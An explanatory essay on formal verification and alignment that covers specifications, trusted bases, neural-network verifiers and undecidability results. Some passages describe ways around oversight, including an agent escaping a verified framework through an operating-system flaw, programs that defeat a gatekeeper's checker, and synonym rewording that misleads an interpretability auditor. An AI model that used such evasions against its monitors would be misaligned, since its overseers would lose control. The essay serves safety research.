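# Formal verification of alignment properties and the limits of verifiable proxies for intent

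## What a formal proof about an AI system does and does not say

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a written requirement, usually with another program checking every step. Chip makers have relied on it for decades, and programmers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code, where one overlooked case can be expensive. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Tests of an AI system cover only the situations the testers tried, so some researchers have proposed proving that a system is safe instead. How much such a proof could establish depends on what proofs about software establish in general, and a very small program can illustrate most of this.

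### The parts of a proof

To prove something about a program that sorts a list of numbers, one first needs a *specification*, which states what the program must or must not do in a language a machine can check. The specification could require the output to be in increasing order, meaning that for any positions i < j, the number at i is no greater than the number at j. The proof also needs a *formal semantics* of the programming language, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. Without it, no theorem can refer to the program's behaviour.

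A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a system satisfies the specification, or whether a proof that it does is valid. Some verifiers search for the proof themselves. Others take a finished proof, called a *proof certificate*, written in steps small enough for a simple program to check. A person or an AI can produce the certificate by any method, even an unreliable one, because users need to trust only the checker.

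A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it certifies every system that meets it. Neither property is enough alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Toolmakers usually insist on soundness and accept some incompleteness, so a refusal to certify the sorting program may mean either that the program is wrong or that the tool could not find the proof.

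Testing checks a program only on the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof covers every input the model allows, even when there are infinitely many, as with lists of numbers. Suppose a program sorts correctly except on lists of exactly 4,097 items, for which a programmer wrote a faulty shortcut. Ten thousand tests on shorter lists will all pass, but an attempted proof will fail because it has to cover the shortcut too. A proof holds only under the model's assumptions, so one that assumes the list fits in memory establishes nothing about lists that do not.

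### The empty list

A specification that only requires a sorting program's output to be in order has a well-known weakness, which *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce its work on faulty specifications. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers that could be out of order. A sound verifier will therefore certify it. Every tool can work correctly and still leave the user with a sorting program that deletes the data.

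A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. If "the same items" means only that every number in one list also appears in the other, a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 still passes. The clause must therefore require that every value v occur as many times in the output as in the input. With both clauses, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output, so no program can pass without sorting the list.

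A specification is *too weak* if it accepts more than people want, as the original one does, and *too strong* if it rejects something they want. If the engineer had written "strictly increasing" in the first clause, no program could satisfy both clauses on the input 3, 1, 3, because no arrangement of those numbers is strictly increasing. The verifier would then correctly reject a working sorting program. A *faithful* specification accepts exactly the behaviour that people want.

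An ordinary test that gave the empty-list program 3, 1, 2 and expected 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the fault. The expected answer contains information about what the user wanted that the weak specification lacked, so this example is not a general argument for testing over proof. A verifier can't use that information unless somebody writes it down. Amster and colleagues took 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and specification from a collection of textbook programs, and the code passed verification in every case.

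### Four levels at which a claim can fail

The missing clause is a failure at one of four levels. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Zac Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, distinguished them as the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and "base-level reality". Formal methods of every kind have substantial difficulty bridging each gap between neighbouring levels.

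A *property* is something that should always or never be true, in the words of the people concerned. They can choose the wrong one. A clinic that asks for its waiting list in order of arrival may need the urgent cases first, and sorting the list correctly by arrival won't help. The *specification* is the attempt to write the property down for a machine. If it requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The *implementation* is the code that runs, which can differ from the code in the proof. For instance, the proof may treat numbers as unlimited in size while the machine stores them in 64 bits. *Physical reality* includes memory chips that flip a bit, power cuts, and a colleague who feeds the sorted list into software that expects the opposite order.

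A case from 2026 gives an idea of where failures turn up once people have done the proving well. AI agents had rewritten zlib, a common data-compression library, in Lean, a language in which programs and machine-checked proofs about them sit side by side. Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's chief architect, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems concerns any data of less than a gigabyte: compressing it and then decompressing it gives back the original. (Taken alone, that theorem would also hold of two functions that copy the data and compress nothing, which is the empty list over again.)

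*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) then describes how an AI agent tested the code with fuzzers, programs that run software on many mutated inputs. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, a remarkable result for a library of this type, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It took the size of the contents from the file's header and tried to reserve that much memory, so a 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code beneath every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, and for n close to 2⁶⁴ that sum wraps around to a tiny number, leaving a buffer of about 23 bytes for far more data.

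The runtime was part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that the proof itself does not check. The trusted base always includes the specification, and usually the semantics, the verifier, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. Researchers can shrink it by proving properties of its parts, but they cannot eliminate it.

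A formal proof about an AI system can leave out the AI model itself. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a theorem about PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is the software that turns a language model's outputs into actions. The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and shows that, whatever action it emits of the types the framework recognises, the framework lets through only what a written policy permits. The proof therefore does not depend on the model's training, ability or motives. It does depend on trusting the policy, the definitions that link the proof's abstract model to the code, the verifier and compiler, a little glue code, and the assumption that every effect on the outside world passes through the framework. An agent that escaped through a flaw in the operating system would break that last assumption, and the theorem would not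 apply to it. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend also running the framework inside a conventional sandbox.

### Intent, and what stands in for it

*Intent*, the top level of the ladder, is what the people concerned want from a system, including what they have not written down. A *verifiable proxy* is anything checkable that takes its place, such as a specification, a test suite, or a reward or score used in training. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between informal requirements and precise program behaviour the "intent gap" and points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. This gap has always existed in software, but it matters more in alignment because alignment is entirely about intent.

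The properties people call "alignment" differ greatly in how hard they are to state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, treats an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safety property as a logical formula that the sequence either satisfies or violates. The rule that an agent must log in before it reads customer data can then be written in one line of temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, as ¬read W login, or "no read unless a login has come first". By contrast, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a taxonomy for testing language models, includes honesty, non-manipulation and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting human control and correction. The table lists properties in approximate order from easiest to hardest to state.

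| Property | What a checker would have to know |
|---|---|
| Never send data to this address | The destination of each outgoing message |
| Never pay out more than a set sum | The amounts of all payments so far |
| Never read customer data before logging in | The order of the agent's actions |
| Never reveal private information | Which pieces of text count as private, and towards whom |
| Accept correction and shutdown | How the system would act if people tried to stop it, in situations that have not arisen yet |
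| Do not deceive | What is true, and what the system itself represents as true |
| Do not manipulate the user | How the user reasons, and how the user would have reasoned without the system's influence |

The first three rows concern events that software can record. Moon and Varshney's method can enforce properties of this type, along with bans on deleting files, but they state that it does not cover truthfulness or non-deception. An agent would still satisfy the rule in the first row if it sent the data to a different address whose owner then forwarded it. If the intent was to keep the data inside the company, the specification is too weak, and a list of permitted addresses would work better than a list of forbidden ones.

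The last row is also hard because hardly any of what defines manipulation is visible in the text a system produces. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks it down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. "Most people in your position take the insurance" may be useful information for one customer and may play on the anxiety of another, so no rule about the words alone can separate the two cases. An engineer could still prove a related property, for example that a system never sends a message that some classifier scores above a threshold for manipulation. That proof would only be about the classifier's scores, so its value for the user would depend on how well they track manipulation.

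Even where a formal version exists, translation can also introduce errors. On one benchmark covered by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### How far machine proof has come

Finding proofs has become much less of an obstacle. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which dozens of its Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

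The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. Their joint statement, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), treats the theorem and its proof separately. The formal wording of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year before anyone had a proof. Volunteers put this wording in its own file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports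 that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This much checking is useful because proof checkers do fail. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes to a July release, describes a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of "false", and therefore of anything, past Lean's core checker. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function and the compiled version gave different answers for an extremely large position, so a proof that used both answers could derive a contradiction. This failure was not in the core checker. The proof relied on an optional shortcut that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and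 Lean's list of axioms showed that it did. The standard defences against both kinds of failure are independent checkers and an inspection of the axioms, and the Riemann proof has had both.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest procedure for both. Even that procedure assumes, among other things, that no single bug affects all the checkers and that no human has misread the theorem. Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement.

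For the Riemann hypothesis, this last assumption is modest, because the hypothesis fits into one sentence (all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function have real part 1/2) and mathematicians agree on what it means. A reader who accepts a few lines of Lean and the checkers doesn't need to read the other 17 million lines. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though the formula means something else. Experts can catch that trick because they know what the formula should be.

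There is no agreed statement of what "aligned" means. The usual candidates are reward models (models trained to score outputs the way people would), collections of human preferences, and written principles, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that these shift the alignment problem into the specification. An expert could check that a Lean definition called "Aligned" was well formed and that a proof using it was valid, but would have no agreed statement to compare the definition with.

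## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Nobody can yet define "aligned" precisely enough for a proof checker, but engineers can state many narrower properties of an AI model exactly, and a verifier can check some of these directly on the trained weights. A simple neural network consists of layers of multiplications and additions with a simple nonlinear function between them, so it has a precise formal semantics if one ignores rounding errors. A programmer can explain why each line of a sorting program is there, but training produces thousands or billions of numbers with no such explanation, and the verifier has to reason about all of them together.

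### Turning a network into constraints

Most proofs about networks have the same form. An engineer describes a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verifier tries to show that no input in the region produces a forbidden output. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the procedure:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Let x lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that y must never exceed 0.6. The verifier collects five constraints:

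1. 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 (the input region)
2. a = ReLU(x)
3. b = ReLU(x − 0.5)
4. y = a − b
5. y > 0.6 (the forbidden output)

It then searches for values of x, a, b and y that satisfy all five. Any solution is a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the property. If the verifier proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every x in the region.

Apart from the two ReLUs, these constraints are linear, and standard algorithms solve linear constraints quickly. A ReLU is either *active*, passing its input through, or *inactive*, returning 0, and once its state is known it is linear too. A verifier could therefore solve one linear problem for each combination of states. Two units have four combinations, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so practical verifiers depend on ruling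 out most combinations without checking each one.

### Bounds and splits

The fastest way to rule out combinations is to calculate how large and how small each quantity can get. In the example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges puts y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.6. In fact, y can't reach 1, because that would require both ReLU(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 0.5.

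Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half the second unit is inactive, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. In the upper half both units are active, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the property holds. The upper-half proof depends on the two x's cancelling. Interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated, so even after the split it would still give an upper bound of 1 for y.

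Tracking such connections gives better bounds. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a *zonotope* as a centre plus a set of directions, along each of which a point can move by any amount between −1 and 1. Here the verifier can write x = 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, and carry e through the network. The first unit returns 0.5 + 0.5e. The second bends at e = 0, so the verifier encloses its output in a straight band, 0.125 + 0.25e ± 0.125. Subtracting gives y = 0.375 + 0.25e ± 0.125, which lies between 0 and 0.75, a much closer bound but still not close enough.

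A verifier can also bound each ReLU by straight lines whose slope it can choose. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least α(x − 0.5), so y is at most x − α(x − 0.5). This upper bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 1 again, but any α above 0.8 proves the property, and α = 1 gives the exact maximum of 0.5.

| Method | Range it gives for y | Proves y ≤ 0.6? |
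|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| Zonotope | 0 to 0.75 | No |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Split at x = 0.5, then solve each linear piece | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |

In a network with thousands of units, no choice of slopes is tight everywhere. The verifier then picks a unit whose state is uncertain, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, calculates new bounds for each and repeats. A verifier that only calculates bounds is sound but incomplete, and adding splits makes it complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. The strongest current tools combine bounds and splits, according to the report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, chooses its slopes by gradient ascent, much as weights are chosen in training.

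### Aircraft collision avoidance in 2017

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with perhaps 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues then built Reluplex and applied it to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network receives five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right). The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Together the networks took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters.

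Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily lets the input and output of a ReLU be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It never had more than 69 of a possible 300 splits open at once. The table lists some of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tried to prove.

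| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never advise "clear" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks in each version | 8 and 3.5 hours |
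| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The two failures had different causes. In the last row, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, a real fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining. In the second row, the specification was too strong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear" can score worst even when the other aircraft is far away, and the team decided this was acceptable. A verifier reports both cases in the same way, so people have to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

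These proofs were about the advice itself and did not show that an aircraft following it would avoid a collision, which also depends on how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that step to future work. Reluplex also did not guarantee soundness, because it used floating-point arithmetic.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. At the July 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Reluplex took 110 hours to check the property in the first row of the table on 41 networks and could not settle it on four others, while the French tool PyRAT takes under three seconds per network. Some of this gain comes from hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor, but most of it must come from better methods.

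α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits in a given region | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
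| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 127 proved, 33 refuted, of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels leave the label unchanged | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing any pixels by up to 1/255 leaves the label unchanged | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence leaves its class unchanged | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |

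The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property on it. Difficulty depends more on the size of the input region, how many units change state inside it and which operations the network contains. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a simple method could already solve and uses unusually shallow and narrow networks to make verification more feasible.

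A tool called Act reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that result deserves little weight. The benchmark's designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" would probably go unnoticed, and Act gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proof certificates, which would remove the need to trust the verifiers.

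Training a network to allow guarantees of this kind also reduces its accuracy. The competition report includes results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One of them, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of each pixel's range, labelled 83.5 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent as correct under every such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

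### Language models

It is hard to say what the input region should be for a language model. Images do not raise this problem, because any small change to an image's pixels gives another image. There is nothing between two words. Listing the inputs does not work either. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows some 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof over so many strings is feasible only if a compact rule, such as a grammar, describes them. Otherwise, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try nearly all of them in the worst case.

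Most researchers work instead with *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its text. The sentence classifiers in the table are an example, and they come closer to an alignment property than anything else in the competition. EU law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The designers of the benchmark took questions of this sort, generated rewordings of each and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each question and its rewordings. The property is that a small network recognises every point in the box as the question. (Part of the benchmark does the same for medical queries.)

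A proof of this property covers only the small network, not the model that produced the 30 numbers or the chatbot that has to answer. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and some of the 662 counterexamples may be points in the box that correspond to no sentence, so neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over directly to text.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tested whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in the prompt's embeddings can shift by up to 0.002. The method indicated that it does for 45 of 50 prompts when only the 20 likeliest tokens were compared, and for 20 of 50 when the whole vocabulary was included. These results are not quite proofs, because part of the error bound is estimated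 by sampling. The researchers doubled that estimate as a safety margin, and a deliberate search for counterexamples found none.

The region is also tiny. By the team's calibration, a shift of 0.002 is about 7 per cent of the change from swapping a token for its nearest neighbour, so the region contains no sentence other than the original. A certificate for it is evidence of the model's numerical stability, but not of how the model would respond to different words.

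A further approach replaces the transformer with something easier to analyse. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, proved properties of programs in C-RASP, a small language that captures much of what transformers can compute, such as checking whether brackets balance. Their proofs cover strings of any length, and learning and verifying each example program took at most five minutes. But the team's software learned these programs from examples. There is no practical way to convert a trained transformer into such a program, and the proofs do not carry over to a transformer trained on the same task.

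### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

The methods so far don't use any understanding of how a network computes its output. Such an understanding can make a proof much shorter. The two-unit network from the beginning caps its input at 0.5, because the second unit subtracts whatever the first lets through above that point. Knowing this, we can prove y ≤ 0.6 in one line. If we knew only that the first unit passes x along and the second subtracts a nonnegative amount, we could prove only that y ≤ 1.

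*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such explanations in trained networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of K numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. Researchers turn their explanation into a verifier program, which reads the model's weights and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. They then judge the explanation by how close this guaranteed accuracy is to the real one and how much computation the proof takes.

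Suppose that a model reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running it on every possible list proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is long because it takes 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, runs. An explanation of the model might be that its attention goes mostly to the largest number, which the remaining weights then copy to the output. The verifier can then work with the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers, checking how much more attention the larger one receives and assuming the worst about everything else in the list. If the copying still succeeds under that assumption, the model is right on every list of that type. Otherwise, the verifier has to count those lists as errors, even if the model gets them right.

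Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade the explanation. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered, which they call structureless error. For example, if 100 unexplained terms could each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction, and their signs are as good as random, they will mostly cancel and leave a total of around 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always be right, but the proof will still fail. In a deeper network, each layer's leftover error feeds into the next, so the allowance keeps growing. The transformers in the study had a single layer and did a toy task. Gross and colleagues suggest that arguments about typical cases might avoid the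 problem, but the result would no longer be a worst-case guarantee.

More recent work on GPT-2 shows how much of a real language model remains unexplained in this sense. Researchers often interpret such models through a stand-in, a second network that imitates one layer and has features a person can label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can depart from its layer when someone rewords the input. They found a substantial gap at every layer, and larger gaps at later layers. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier in mind cut the certified gap by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 under rewording.

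In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, an auditor who reads the features sees "cultivating a pathogen" and refuses the request. When words in the request are replaced with synonyms, the features indicate workplace culture instead, and the request is allowed. This instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases. Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle the full model.

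### Why "does not deceive" does not fit the form

Most of the image results above prove *local robustness*. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. This property depends only on the network's input-output function, so two networks that compute the same function are equally robust, however different they are inside. One of the competition's benchmarks relies on this by rewriting networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

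Robustness also requires only that the answer stay the same as at x, not that it be right. With images, a person has already labelled x, and the proof extends that judgement to nearby inputs. Without such a label, the proof shows only that the answers are consistent, so a chatbot that tells the same lie however the user phrases the question counts as robust.

Proving that a model does not deceive would require a set of forbidden outputs. For a customer-service model that answers questions about parcels, "Your parcel left on Monday" is true of some parcels and false of others, so a list of forbidden sentences will not work. An engineer could instead include the warehouse record in the input and forbid any answer that contradicts it. This rule could be written down for a fixed set of questions and answers, and a verifier might prove that a small enough model follows it. Such a proof would be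 useful, and it is probably the closest that the current form of proof can come to proving honesty.

Agreement with a record is only a proxy for honesty. If the record is wrong and the model repeats it, the customer gets a false answer but nobody has deceived them. If the model contradicts the record, it may have made a mistake or misled the customer on purpose. The output is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in what the model represents as true. The proxy also allows true answers that mislead, such as "We have processed your order" to a customer who will take it to mean that the parcel has left.

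Verifiers can bound a network's internal quantities as well as its outputs, as Zhang and colleagues do for attention. Suppose researchers had found a quantity t inside the model that is positive exactly when the model represents "the parcel has left" as true. They could easily write a formula that forbids the model from stating that the parcel has left when t is negative. The hard part is finding t and showing that it keeps its meaning over the whole input region, not only on the examples used to find it. Ladner and Althoff's results suggest that current methods of reading a model's internal state are far from achieving this.

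The input region is also hard to specify. A useful guarantee against deception would have to cover long conversations, documents and tool results, including situations where deception would be advantageous, and nobody has a compact description of that set. Proofs about networks are better suited to small components with a narrow task. The sentence benchmark's designers propose using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, where a proof can show that the filter recognises a known kind of question across a stated range of inputs. The proof does not cover whether the larger model then answers honestly.

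## Arguments that alignment cannot be verified in general

Current proofs cover small networks and narrow properties. Better tools may extend them, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that no verifier could check alignment for AI systems in general, even if everyone agreed on a formal definition of "aligned". Their arguments are based on undecidability, the amount of computation required, and the fact that a system's behaviour on some inputs does not determine its behaviour on the rest.

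### Undecidability

A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own code. G loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G receives its own code, H's output about it is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

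Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to every non-trivial semantic property of programs, so all such properties are undecidable. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof is short. Take a program that runs forever without doing anything visible, and suppose that it counts as aligned. Choose any program q that does not. Given a program p and an input x, write a new program r that first runs p on x in private and then, if p stops, behaves like q. If p runs forever, r never does anything visible, so r is aligned. If p stops, r behaves like q, so r is not aligned. Anyone who could decide whether r is aligned could therefore solve the halting problem. (If doing nothing counts as misaligned, the same argument works with an aligned q.)

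Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. An AI system is a computer program, with no fixed limit on its running time or memory.
2. Alignment is a non-trivial semantic property.
3. No algorithm decides a non-trivial semantic property for every program.

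It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every AI system, whether the system is aligned.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One example program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is only a few lines long, but it is safe to run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been neither proved nor disproved.

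Pérez-Acle also shows that some rules are harder to verify than others. If the rule is "never open the safe", watching a program will eventually expose any violation, but no method can certify every program that complies. If the rule is "answer every request eventually", no method can confirm every violation either, because a program that has not answered yet may just be slow.

Any sound set of rules also fails to certify some program that never opens the safe and is about as long as the rules themselves. This program searches for evidence that the rules certify it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Sound rules can never certify it, because it would then find that evidence and open the safe. Its search therefore never succeeds, and the safe stays shut.

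The assumption of unlimited time and memory is unrealistic. With a limit of T steps the question becomes decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and see what it does. But a program can run the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker gives its verdict well before the limit, the program has time to make that verdict wrong, so a checker that is always right must sometimes run for about as long as the program does. Finite memory does not help much either, because a machine with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2³⁰⁰ states before it has to repeat one.

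Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6 per cent of them opened the safe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step trial run missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step run missed none at any length. Random programs are a poor model of code from an AI agent trying to get past the gatekeeper, but a gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot certify. The agent then gains nothing by writing unverifiable code, though the gatekeeper also refuses some safe programs.

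### The cost of checking

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so questions about it are usually decidable. Critics can still object that deciding them takes too long. Computer scientists call a method fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *P* is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and *NP* is the class of problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution.

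Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a property is in NP, because checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the network once. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast method for settling every question of this type exists if and only if P = NP, which nobody had proved or disproved as of early December 2026.

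A stronger argument used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for n variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis says that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with n. Since any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network of similar size, verification would also take exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", October 2026). This removed the usual reason for thinking that these problems need exponential time.

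The difference could be large. For 300 ReLUs, 2^√300 is only about 160,000, far less than 2³⁰⁰. But the refutation does not by itself provide a faster verifier. Translating a network into a logic puzzle can make the problem bigger. If 300 ReLUs became 300² variables, a method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would still take 2³⁰⁰ steps. A method can also be faster than exponential but still much slower than polynomial.

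Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This problem is closely related to finding a counterexample, because a system is safe exactly if no counterexample exists. Yao extends the result to systems that are allowed some errors, but only if the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible rate above zero. For example, if a system receives 30-bit inputs, all equally likely, a single bad input gives an error rate of about one in a billion, so any tolerance below that permits no errors.

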